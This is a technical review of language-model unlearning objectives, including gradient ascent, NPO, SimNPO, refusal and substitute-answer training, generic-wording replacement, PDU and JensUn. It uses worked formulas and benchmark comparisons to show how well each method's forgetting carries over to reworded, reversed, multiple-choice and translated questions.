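# Which Language Model Unlearning Objectives Generalize Best to Unseen Phrasings and Formats

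## What it means for unlearning to generalize

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen part of its training data. For a large language model, that part might be a private person's address, a copyrighted novel or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of the field, lists the European Union's GDPR among the laws that drive interest in unlearning. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Safety is another motive. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) argues that a company could remove hazardous knowledge before serving a model, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals has nothing left to extract.

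The alternative to unlearning is to delete the offending documents and retrain the model from scratch. This is too expensive to be practical for a large model, and deletion requests keep arriving. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who file requests 31 days apart. The GDPR allows 30 days for each, so the developer cannot handle both in one retraining run. The documents are also hard to find because a model may have learned a single fact from many different pages. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares tracking them all down to looking for a needle in a haystack. Most unlearning methods instead briefly train the finished model further or directly edit its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

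The forget set contains the texts or question-answer pairs that state what the model should forget. The retain set contains the texts or questions that the developer uses to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. A retain-only model is trained without the forget set and serves as the reference for perfect forgetting because it never learned the material.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses facts about invented people so that retain-only models take little compute to train. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, and the paper provides models trained on all of them. In the hardest version of the task, the forget set covers 20 authors and the retain set covers the other 180. The starting models had never read about any of these people, so training one on only the 180 gives a true retain-only model. For facts learned in a model's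 original training, retraining is generally infeasible and outside auditors cannot get the data, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Tests on real facts therefore mostly have to compare the model before and after unlearning.

Where a retain-only model exists, it turns forgetting into a number. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, start from the probability that each model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, and define residual access as

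residual access = (unlearned − retain-only) ÷ (original − retain-only)

Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80, the retain-only model 0.08 (from guessing) and the unlearned model 0.26. Residual access is then 0.18 ÷ 0.72 = 0.25, so a quarter of the original gap remains. A value of 1 means that unlearning changed nothing, and 0 means that the unlearned model matches the retain-only model. The value is negative when the unlearned model gives the right answer a lower probability than the retain-only model does, which is no better than 0. Lee and colleagues apply a membership test, which guesses from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. They treat abnormally low probabilities as a privacy leak too, because these also single the text out.

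### One fact asked seven ways

Suppose a model has learned that Tamsin Oduya, an invented novelist, was born in Lisbon on 4 March 1961 and wrote a crime novel called *The Harbour Auditor*. A developer wants the model to forget her birthplace and applies unlearning using only the question in the first row below.

| Form | Wording | Answer that gives the fact away |
|---|---|---|
| Training question | In which city was the novelist Tamsin Oduya born? | Lisbon |
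| Paraphrase | What is Tamsin Oduya's birthplace? | Lisbon |
| Reverse question | Which crime novelist was born in Lisbon on 4 March 1961? | Tamsin Oduya |
| Indirect question | The author of *The Harbour Auditor* comes from which city? | Lisbon |
| Blank to fill | Tamsin Oduya, a native of ____, writes crime novels. | Lisbon |
| Multiple choice | Where was Tamsin Oduya born? (A) Porto (B) Lisbon (C) Seville (D) Genoa | B |
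| Another language | Dans quelle ville est née la romancière Tamsin Oduya ? | Lisbonne |

Every row after the first is a held-out probe: a question about a forget fact whose wording, format or language the developer did not use in unlearning. Whether a question is held out depends only on the training data, so the fill-in-the-blank question would no longer test anything new if the developer had also trained on it. *SAUL* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, rewords every TOFU question under strict rules (same meaning, same answer, no more than three consecutive words copied) and uses the new versions only for testing. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) allows training on plain and reverse questions but keeps indirect ones for the test. It also uses one language model to write the training variants and a different one to write the test variants,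 so that a method cannot benefit from fitting one model's style.

Each row tests a different weakness. The paraphrase keeps the author's name and changes the words around it. The reverse question swaps the two ends of the fact, and a model that has learned to avoid "Lisbon" after "Oduya" may have learned nothing about avoiding "Oduya" after "Lisbon". *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) explains that the multiple-choice item is difficult because the answer is now the letter B, and unlearning on the training question never made "B" less likely. The French question changes both the wording of the question and the spelling of the answer. Skow and colleagues record the language of the question and the language of the answer separately, since a person can ask in French and want the reply in English.

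If unlearning has also removed the model's link between *The Harbour Auditor* and Oduya, a wrong answer to the indirect question is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the birthplace. Whether that link should survive depends on the unlearning request. Maini and colleagues distinguish forgetting everything about a person from forgetting the answer to one question, and TOFU covers only the first. Oduya's case is the second, so the model should still know that Oduya wrote the book, and the indirect question is a fair test.

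Under-forgetting means that the fact can still be obtained through some probe. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if none of its questions brings it out. The leak rate is the share of forget facts that at least one probe still reveals. An average success rate can hide a leak. A method that blocks six of the seven questions about Oduya succeeds 86 percent of the time, yet anyone who tries all seven gets the birthplace. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared software framework for such tests, cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple rewording raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

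The strict count tends to rise with the number of probes, because each probe is another chance to fail. It also depends on the kind of probe, since a model that knows nothing still picks the right letter on a four-option question a quarter of the time. Leak rates from tests with different numbers or kinds of probes therefore can't be compared directly.

Over-forgetting is the opposite failure, in which the model loses knowledge or fluency outside the forget set. After unlearning Oduya's birthplace, a model might no longer be able to say where the poet Fernando Pessoa was born (also Lisbon), or which river runs through the city. When Maini and colleagues unlearned 5% of their invented authors with one common method, scores fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts about the world. In other runs, models began to produce gibberish, repeating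 one word over and over.

Peleg and colleagues describe unlearning as an asymmetric generalization problem because the model must forget a few facts however it is asked about them, but keep everything else it knows, which nobody can list. In practice, the retain set marks the boundary between what to forget and what to keep, and closely related facts can fall on opposite sides of it. In Jin and colleagues' example, a model that has forgotten Stephen King should not be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

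The same model can easily have both failures. If training on the question about Oduya teaches it to refuse anything of the form "In which city was … born?", it will refuse the question about Pessoa and still choose B.

### The objectives

An unlearning method's objective is either the loss it minimizes during training or the closed-form edit it applies to the model. Five families of objectives account for most of the comparisons.

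- Some objectives lower the probability of the forget text, making "Lisbon" less likely after the training question, either by running ordinary training in reverse (gradient ascent) or, as in the method that *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced, by treating the text as a rejected answer with no preferred answer beside it.
- Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about the target.
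- Training on a substitute answer puts another reply in the old one's place, so that the model learns, say, that Oduya comes from Porto.
- Representation steering acts on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and pushes them off course on forget text while holding them steady on harmless text; Li and colleagues called their version CUT, and later papers know it as RMU.
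- Concept erasure goes after the name itself, as in the edit by Ye and colleagues that takes seconds and makes a model handle "Stephen King" as if the words were "Donald Trump".

The replacement target is what the model learns to produce or represent in place of the forgotten content, such as a refusal, "Porto" or "Donald Trump". Gradient ascent has no replacement target, because it makes one answer unlikely without specifying what the model should say instead. Peleg and colleagues found that methods of this kind can produce gibberish or harmful false claims about real people, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to protect someone.

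### The benchmarks on which most methods started

Researchers first tested most of these methods on four public benchmarks, all from 2024. By Dorna and colleagues' count, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP are the three most cited and used. None of the four covers all seven questions about Oduya.

TOFU (Maini et al.), published in January, is the dataset of 200 invented authors. The paper raises the question of whether unlearning carries over to other phrasings, but it tests the forget questions in their training wording. It rewords the answers instead, to check whether the model still prefers a restated true answer to similar false ones. TOFU includes only the first of the seven forms.

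WMDP, released in March, consists of several thousand expert-written, four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Methods usually unlearn from research papers and code documents, so WMDP tests whether unlearning generalizes to one new format, but not to others. A model could score low and still explain the same material in free text.

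RWKU, from June, targets 200 famous people and supplies only their names, so a method has to generate its own training text. It was by far the broadest of the four, with more than 13,000 probes. Jin and colleagues included fill-in-the-blank questions, reworded plain questions, and nine kinds of adversarial question, among them multiple choice, reverse questions, synonyms for key terms, and questions in French, German and Spanish. Peleg and colleagues object that the reverse and synonym questions are not tied to specific facts, which makes it hard to tell whether any one fact has been removed.

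MUSE, from July, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It prompts the model with the start of a passage to see whether the model continues it word for word, asks plain questions about the text, and runs the membership test. The questions change the format modestly, since the unlearning data is running text. MUSE does not test forgetting with reverse questions, multiple choice or other languages.

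None of the four contains an indirect question. Later test sets have each added one or two of the missing ways of asking, and the one by Skow and colleagues covers 174 pairings of language and script. Still, a method's early reputation often rests on a benchmark that left out most of the ways a person might ask a question.

A developer choosing between unlearning objectives has two questions to answer. The first is which objective leaves the fewest facts recoverable by held-out probes while keeping the rest of the model intact. The second is whether an objective that does this well removes the knowledge from the weights or only suppresses it, so that the knowledge stays in the weights but out of the model's answers.

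How much it matters whether knowledge is removed or only suppressed depends on the purpose of unlearning. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require real removal, while suppressing the output may be enough to filter harmful knowledge. Access also matters, because a person who can download the weights can train the model further, and suppressed knowledge may come back.

Papers use "removal" and "suppression" inconsistently. Ren and colleagues classify methods by their designers' intent, so they count gradient ascent and its relatives as removal, though they warn that many such methods may only suppress in practice. Peleg and colleagues classify the same relatives as suppression, which they define as making an answer less likely without training a refusal. Neither label shows what happened inside a particular model. The probes in the table can't show this alone either,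 because a model could fail all seven questions about Oduya and still have "Lisbon" in its weights.

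## Objectives that lower the probability of the forget text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

In the formulas below, x is a prompt from the forget set and y is its answer. If the forget set is running text, y is the text. The model being trained to unlearn gives y probability p after x, and the original model gave it probability p_ref. Only p changes during unlearning.

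### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training minimizes −log p. Gradient ascent flips the sign:

gradient ascent loss = average over the forget set of log p

Suppose the model initially gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.80 after the training question about Tamsin Oduya. The loss starts at −0.22 and falls to −4.6 when the probability is 0.01 and to −13.8 when it is one in a million. The loss has no minimum, so training has no natural end.

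Another problem with gradient ascent is that its updates are largest for facts the model has already forgotten. For a one-token answer, each step lowers the answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. In ordinary training this factor shrinks as the model learns, which makes the updates smaller, but in gradient ascent it grows, from 0.20 at the start to 0.99 once the probability of "Lisbon" has fallen to 0.01.

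*Negative Preference Optimization* attributes what it calls catastrophic collapse to this. In its test of unlearning 1% of the TOFU authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retain-only model at the sixth training step and then got much worse. The paper found no pattern in when the best step occurs, so it is hard for a developer to know when to stop.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of collapse. When asked about the jobs of an invented author's parents, a TOFU model repeated the word "always" over and over. Three standard forgetting metrics gave this reply a perfect score of zero. The model gave the same reply when asked which city the Acropolis is in.

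Gradient difference adds a term that trains the model normally on the retain set:

gradient difference loss = average over the forget set of log p + λ × average over the retain set of −log p

Here λ is the retain weight, which the developer chooses. In a common variant, described by Ren and colleagues, the retain term instead penalizes departures from the original model's next-token probabilities on retain text. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ascent term still came to dominate the updates, as one would expect because its gradient grows. One fix in Ren and colleagues' survey scales the forget and retain gradients to the same length before combining them.

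The retain term preserves much of the model's utility. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B. Plain gradient ascent reduced the model's utility score from 0.62 to 0.00, while gradient difference kept it at 0.56. Neither method came close to the retain-only model on forget quality, which is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's answers with the retain-only model's. Researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as success, and gradient difference scored about 0.000000004.

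### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, which raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Dropping the preferred half of the formula leaves

NPO loss = average over the forget set of (2/b) × log(1 + (p/p_ref)^b)

where b is a positive constant that the developer sets (the papers write it as β). The loss starts at (2/b) × log 2 and falls towards 0 as p shrinks, so it has a floor.

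The gradient shows how NPO differs from gradient ascent. Write r for p/p_ref.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of (2/b) × log(1 + r^b) is (2/b) × 1/(1 + r^b) × the gradient of r^b.
2. The gradient of r^b is b × r^b × the gradient of log r.
3. Since p_ref is constant, the gradient of log r equals the gradient of log p, which is the gradient ascent gradient.

The two b's cancel, and multiplying top and bottom by p_ref^b gives

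NPO gradient = 2p^b/(p^b + p_ref^b) × gradient ascent gradient

NPO is gradient ascent with a weight on each example. If an answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, its weight at b = 1 is 2 × 0.01/1.01, or about 0.02. At b = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the power 0.1, which gives 0.01^0.1 = 0.63, so the weight is 2 × 0.63/1.63, or about 0.77.

| p as a share of p_ref | Gradient ascent | NPO weight, b = 0.1 | NPO weight, b = 1 |
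|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.40 | 0.000002 |

At b = 1, the forget term has almost no effect by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than at the start. This keeps the model stable but limits how far forgetting goes, since further training adds little. At b = 0.1, the weight doesn't drop to 0.02 until p is about 10^−20 of its starting value. A low b therefore allows much more forgetting but brings back much of the risk of collapse. As b goes to 0, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

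*Negative Preference Optimization* proves a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. This result applies to language models only with some care, because the paper's TOFU experiments use AdamW, an optimizer that largely cancels out the overall scale of the gradient. NPO's gradient weight therefore matters mostly because it shifts the balance of the update toward the retain term and the less-forgotten examples.

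NPO also slows down at a point unrelated to the retain-only model. In the Oduya example, that model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.08, a tenth of the original 0.80. At 0.08, NPO with b = 1 still has a weight of 0.18 and keeps lowering the probability. By the time it has nearly stopped, p is 0.008, a tenth of the retain-only model's probability. The membership test in MUSE detects such abnormally low probabilities.

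With long answers, by contrast, NPO at b = 1 can nearly stop too early. If each token in a 20-token answer loses a fifth of its probability, the whole answer becomes about a hundred times less likely (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01). NPO's updates are then very small, though the model may still prefer every original word.

Even so, NPO was a big improvement. In the paper's experiments on unlearning 10% of TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that got forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving utility. Raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 unexpectedly improved forgetting as well as utility. The paper's tentative explanation is that the retain term preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, much as a model trained only on the retain data would.

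### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues argue that p_ref is a poor measure of how much forgetting an example still needs. Suppose two facts both have a probability of 0.04 partway through unlearning, one down from a p_ref of 0.80 and the other from 0.08. At b = 1, NPO gives the first a weight of 0.10 and the second a weight of 0.67, even though the model is now equally likely to produce either answer.

They also point out that p equals p_ref at the start, so every weight is 1 and NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. Much of its damage to the rest of the model came in these early epochs (passes through the data).

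Their replacement, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula and adjusts for length:

SimNPO loss = average over the forget set of (2/b) × log(1 + p^(b/|y|))

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, so p^(1/|y|) is the typical probability of one token. (The full formula has an optional margin, which the paper sets to 0 by default.) The weight on the gradient ascent gradient becomes

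2p^(b/|y|)/(1 + p^(b/|y|)) × 1/|y|

SimNPO gives a 5-token answer five times the weight of a 25-token answer with the same typical token probability, because NPO did worse on short answers. With 5% of TOFU unlearned, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 on the longer half. On the whole set, SimNPO's forget quality was 0.99 and NPO's was 0.79, with almost the same utility.

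It is less clear whether SimNPO is better than NPO in general. Dorna and colleagues ranked SimNPO first of eight methods, but had reservations about their ranking procedure. Li and colleagues found that NPO did better on 10% of TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B. On their forgetting score, which combines four metrics, SimNPO got 0.18 and NPO got 0.57, the same as the retain-only model.

### Where the removed probability goes

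None of these losses has a replacement target, but probabilities have to add up to 1, so something else must become more likely.

Under softmax, a gradient ascent step lowers the target token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest alternatives gain first. Suppose that after "Tamsin Oduya was born in" the model assigns 0.80 to "Lisbon" and 0.10 to "Portugal", and spreads the remaining 0.10 over thousands of tokens. If unlearning lowers "Lisbon" to 0.008 and the other tokens only keep their relative shares, "Portugal" rises to about 0.50. The model could then still reveal the birthplace in a reply that begins "Portugal's capital".

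Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. Their main example is an invented author who writes in English. NPO lowered the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap between that answer and the model's output from 1.00 to 0.20. But the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

To check that this was a general pattern, they used 10% of TOFU as the forget set. They had the original model generate many answers to each question and sorted the answers by likelihood into three bands: the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. A second language model then judged how close each answer was in meaning to the original.

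The most likely band was the closest in meaning. Answers from the NPO model scored only slightly below that band, above the middle one and well above the retain-only model. During unlearning, both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of the most likely band while lowering that of the target. The gradient ascent model later collapsed and all the probabilities fell, but under NPO the increase lasted.

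The comparison with the retain-only model is stronger evidence than the examples. A model could easily produce "English" without having learned anything about the author, and some of the other questions already contain the supposedly leaked information (one asks how an author's childhood in Taipei inspired him). But one NPO model reproduced the title of an invented book, "The Village That Vanished", which is unlikely to be chance.

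The BS objectives also push down likely alternatives to the forget text. The token version (BS-T) spreads the penalty at each position over the correct token and the model's own top choices, typically the top 10. The sequence version (BS-S) has the model write several confident answers to each forget question and adds them to the forget set.

| Method | TOFU forgetting (retain-only model: 0.57) | TOFU utility | WMDP biology accuracy (chance: 0.25) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
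|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| BS-T | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| BS-S | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The TOFU results are for forgetting 10% of the authors with Llama 3.1 8B, and the WMDP results are for Zephyr 7B. Forgetting improves only slightly. The clearer benefit is that the model keeps more of its general knowledge, which is not what one would expect from the squeezing effect.

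Automatic metrics can miss leaks, as the paper argues, so the language model judge should be the better evidence. But the judge's instructions reserve the top similarity score for answers identical in meaning to the forgotten one, while the paper counts higher similarity as a success for its own methods, which makes the result hard to interpret.

The remedy also has drawbacks. BS-S needs more memory for each extra answer, and more than five answers per question did not fit on an 80 GB GPU. Both versions are sensitive to how much weight the alternative answers get. Some BS-S answers are partly gibberish. When asked about the author who writes in English, one model produced "win linguistic language". Both versions broaden only the set of answers, not the questions, so neither directly addresses reverse questions or questions in French.

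### Should this kind of forgetting carry over to other questions?

One reason to expect these objectives to generalize to unseen phrasings and formats is that the model can unlearn from running text, as in WMDP and MUSE. It then sees no question format that it could learn to treat as a signal, and no stock reply to attach to one. The loss lowers the probability of every token in the text, in whatever contexts the documents provide. This argument doesn't apply to TOFU, which uses question-answer pairs.

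The WMDP column of the table supports the argument. The NPO model unlearned from documents, yet its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell almost to chance. Its general knowledge score also fell, from 0.58 to 0.44, so some of the apparent forgetting may be general damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that methods in this family often over-forget and break the model's written answers to forget questions, a problem that multiple-choice scores can hide.

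The argument against generalization is that the loss directly lowers the probability of only the tokens in the forget text, after the words that precede them there. The reverse, multiple-choice and French questions about Oduya have other answers, which the loss can affect only through the weights they share with the training text. The analysis by Li and colleagues includes a factor that measures how far two texts depend on the same weights, but the loss has no term that controls this overlap.

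On the news half of MUSE, Fan, Liu and colleagues found that NPO cut word-for-word recall from 58 to 3 but lowered the score on questions about the articles only from 63 to 57, compared with 33 for the retain-only model. The model seems to have forgotten the text but kept the facts. SimNPO came closer to the retain-only model, with a question score of 45.

But Li and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on the same benchmark. Their NPO model fell from 64 to 33 on the questions, close to the retain-only model's 32, while their SimNPO model stayed at 60. The two teams used different versions of Llama 2 7B, and Li and colleagues picked their results from ten checkpoints saved during training. Differences in how strongly each team applied each method could easily explain a gap this large.

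## Objectives that train a refusal or a substitute answer

Other objectives supply the replacement target that gradient ascent and NPO lack, and the choice of target affects how far forgetting spreads.

The same refusal sentence can be the training target for every forget question, so the model may learn to refuse whenever a certain name appears. It would then refuse harmless questions about that name and still answer questions that avoid it. A wrong answer such as "Porto" fits only one question. Generic wording provides a new target for every word of a forget text. A flat distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely, removes the old answer without providing a readable replacement.

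In the formulas below, p and p_ref are again the probabilities of the true answer in the model being trained and in the original model. The corresponding probabilities for the replacement answer are q and q_ref.

### Refusals

Rejection tuning relabels the forget questions with refusals and then trains the model normally:

rejection tuning loss = average over the forget set of −log q

This loss does not include the true answer, so the answer's probability falls only because the refusal becomes more likely. The loss also has no term for what the model writes after it has begun "Tamsin Oduya was born in".

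Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the chatbot-training method from which NPO comes. For unlearning, the refusal becomes the preferred answer and the true answer the rejected one:

DPO loss = average over the forget set of (2/b) × log(1 + R^b), where R = (p/p_ref) ÷ (q/q_ref)

If q stays at q_ref, this is the NPO loss. The gradient is

2R^b/(1 + R^b) × (gradient of log p − gradient of log q)

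Because the loss depends only on R, it can fall a long way just because the refusal becomes more likely. If the original model gives "I don't know" a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to 0.50 while "Lisbon" drops from 0.80 to 0.40, then R is 0.5 ÷ 500,000, or one in a million. At b = 1, the weight on the gradient is 0.000002, so DPO has nearly stopped changing the model while "Lisbon" is still at 0.40. If the replacement were "Porto", rising from 0.02 to 0.50 with the same drop in "Lisbon", R would be 0.02 and the weight about 0.04. A smaller b reduces the ratio between the two weights.

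Fan and colleagues, in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared refusal methods with other families on WMDP, using Llama 3 8B. The refusal methods lowered multiple-choice accuracy less, partly because the test takes whichever of the four letters the model rates highest, so even a model that would refuse in words has to pick one. On free-text answers, the refusal methods differed much more from one another, and DPO did best among them. DPO also kept instruction following and arithmetic close to the original model's level.

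Another method, IDK+AP, adds a term that rewards normal answers to retain questions, but it damaged general ability much more. Fan and colleagues attribute this to its log-likelihood loss, which pushes too hard for refusals.

### Plausible wrong answers

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that learning a stock refusal takes drastic changes to the weights because it looks nothing like the answer it replaces. Their method, AltPO, keeps the DPO loss but replaces the refusal with a wrong answer in the style of the true one. Given each question and its true answer, the original model generates five versions of the answer with the facts changed.

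AltPO loss = average over the forget set and the wrong answers of the DPO loss + w × average over the retain set of −log p

Here w is the retain weight. The paper compares AltPO with DPO that trains the model to answer "I don't know", on 10% of TOFU, using Llama 2 7B. The last column shows how often GPT-4o mini judged answers to forget questions sensible and consistent with the question.

| Method | Replacement | Forget quality | Utility | Sensible answers |
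|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO | "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | Five wrong answers | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Retain-only model | – | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The NPO figure in the last column is uncertain, since the paper's ablation reports 0.52. The comparison between DPO and AltPO is fairer than most because Mekala and colleagues tuned every method with a grid search and averaged three runs. AltPO scores higher on both forgetting and utility, so a trade-off between them can't explain its lead. On 1% of TOFU, however, the refusal model gave more sensible answers (1.00 against 0.83), while AltPO stayed ahead on the other two measures.

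The metric behind this result, forget quality, favors methods that train made-up answers. It is higher when the unlearned model resembles the retain-only model, which makes up answers about authors missing from its training data. TOFU also has no reworded or reversed questions, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles them.

In ablations by Mekala and colleagues, training on wrong answers without also making the true ones less likely was not enough to remove the true ones, and forget quality stayed below 10⁻¹¹. Forget quality also varied with the number of wrong answers. It was 0.06 with one, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten.

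Training on one wrong answer teaches the model a new fact, and the model assigned its own replies an average probability of 0.87. With ten wrong answers, this average fell to 0.65. Forget quality dropped at ten, which suggests that the number of wrong answers needs tuning for each task.

The source of the wrong answers matters less. A base Llama 2 model that was not trained on the TOFU authors generated replacements that worked about as well (0.71). This is useful because a model trained on the correct answers may include them in the supposedly wrong ones.

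### Generic wording

AltPO needs question-answer pairs, whereas *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), an early attempt to make a language model forget a whole subject, worked from running text. For each word in the Harry Potter books, the paper aimed to estimate what a model that had never read them would have predicted at that point. Gradient ascent suits this poorly because most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. Penalizing a model for completing "Hello. My name is" with "Harry" would damage its ability to handle the phrase "my name is".

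The method has five steps.

1. Train a copy of the model further on the books. This reinforced model drifts towards Harry Potter even when the prompt barely hints at it, and continues "The scar on his" with "forehead".
2. Ask GPT-4 to list expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic equivalent. "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball" and "Harry" becomes "Jon". The full list has about 1,500 entries.
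3. Swap the generic terms into the text, run the original model on it and record the logits for each next token.
4. Lower the logit of every token that the reinforced model rates higher: generic logit = logit on the swapped text − 5 × max(0, reinforced logit − logit on the swapped text).
5. Take the highest-scoring token at each position as the new label, and train the original model to predict these labels from the original, unswapped text.

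Suppose the model's logits after "Jon studies" are 8 for "magic" and 7 for "art", and the reinforced model's logits after "Harry Potter studies" are 11 and 6. The generic logit for "magic" is 8 − 5 × (11 − 8) = −7, and "art" stays at 7. The model then learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" with "art".

Step 5 uses the original text as input to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. If the developer only replaced the name inside the model, a user could swap the names back. The training also skips repeated mentions of a swapped term within a passage, so that the model doesn't learn to write sentences like "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'".

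The training took about one GPU-hour on Llama 2 7B. Eldan and Russinovich tested it with 300 prompts based on passages from the books, many of which allude to the story without naming it. Their familiarity score, which counts completions that reveal the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell only from 0.440 to 0.414. Swapping names without the reinforced model could lower the familiarity score as much, but it reduced general ability more. Using the reinforced model without the swaps failed on prompts as simple as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

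The model still leaked some knowledge, listing "Hogwarts" among famous fictional schools and supplying "Mudblood" as the insult for wizards with non-magical parents. GPT-4 scored the completions, but was inaccurate enough that the researchers checked the final ones by hand. They expect the method to work less well on textbooks, which have fewer distinctive names to swap. A later variant redirects one concept to another inside the network.

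### A flat output distribution

Entropy maximization gives the model no particular text to produce. At each position of the forget answer, it pushes the model towards giving all V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, 1/V:

entropy loss = average over answer positions of −(1/V) × the sum over the vocabulary of log(probability of each token)

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, point out that this loss barely moves the model once the output is nearly flat. Their primal-dual unlearning method, PDU, works on the logits instead:

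PDU forget loss = average over answer positions of (largest logit − mean logit)²

The loss is 0 only when all logits are equal. A small gap between the largest and mean logits also limits the model's confidence. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a gap of 5 caps every token's probability at about 0.1%, and a gap of 10 caps it at about 15%.

PDU's gradient shrinks to zero as the gap closes, although the paper says it does not vanish. Near a flat output, the gradient on the largest logit is about twice the gap under PDU and about the gap divided by the vocabulary size V under the entropy loss. PDU's gradient is therefore more than 200,000 times larger at this vocabulary size.

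The "primal-dual" part concerns the retain set. The developer sets a limit on the retain loss, for example 10% above its original value, and the method adjusts the retain weight λ after each step:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (retain loss − limit))

If the retain loss goes over the limit, λ grows and training concentrates on the retain set. While the loss is under the limit, λ falls towards 0 and training focuses mostly on forgetting. The limit replaces a hand-picked weight and is easier to interpret.

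On 10% of TOFU with Llama 3.2 3B, PDU scored 0.91 on a combined measure of forgetting, against 0.54 for DPO with refusals and 0.69 for the retain-only model. Scoring well above the retain-only model is more than unlearning requires. PDU also had higher utility than DPO (0.68 against 0.61). Entesari and colleagues kept the retain weight at 1 for every rival method, so some of PDU's lead over DPO may reflect tuning. PDU's limit on the retain loss did not always protect knowledge. On MUSE news with Llama 2 7B, its score on questions about retained articles fell from 0.56 to 0.40, the lowest of the five methods tested.

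### JensUn and JensUn++

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, returned to refusals with a different loss. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P, M) is the sum over tokens of P × log(P/M). Their method, JensUn, uses JS for both parts of the loss:

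JensUn loss = f × average over the forget set of the sum over refusal tokens of JS(model's prediction, refusal token) + r × average over the retain set of the sum over answer tokens of JS(model's prediction, original model's prediction)

The weights f and r are settings, and the default refusal is "No idea". In the forget term, the target distribution puts all its probability on the next refusal token. If the model gives that token probability q, the divergence works out to

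log 2 + ½ × [q log q − (1 + q) log(1 + q)]

The JS loss falls from 0.69 when q is 0 to 0 when q is 1, whereas −log q has no upper bound and reaches 13.8 when q is one in a million. JS also has a smaller gradient. When q is 0.01, the gradient on the refusal token's logit has a magnitude of 0.02 under JS and 0.99 under rejection tuning. The retain term starts at exactly 0, because the model still matches the original, and grows only as the model drifts. Singh and colleagues found that this allowed longer training without collapse.

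JensUn's refusals are still flawed. In later tests by Peleg and colleagues, JensUn models often answered forget questions with "NoNoNoNo…". The same group made four changes to JensUn to create JensUn++.

**The refusal can start in the middle of an answer.** In half of the training examples, the refusal comes straight after the question. In the rest, the method inserts the first i tokens of the true answer before the refusal, with probability proportional to 1/i, so short openings are more likely than long ones. For a four-token answer, the overall chances of inserting one, two, three and four tokens are 24%, 12%, 8% and 6%. The model is also trained to predict the first word of the refusal at every position inside the inserted part. For example, it learns that "Unfortunately" should follow "Tamsin Oduya was".

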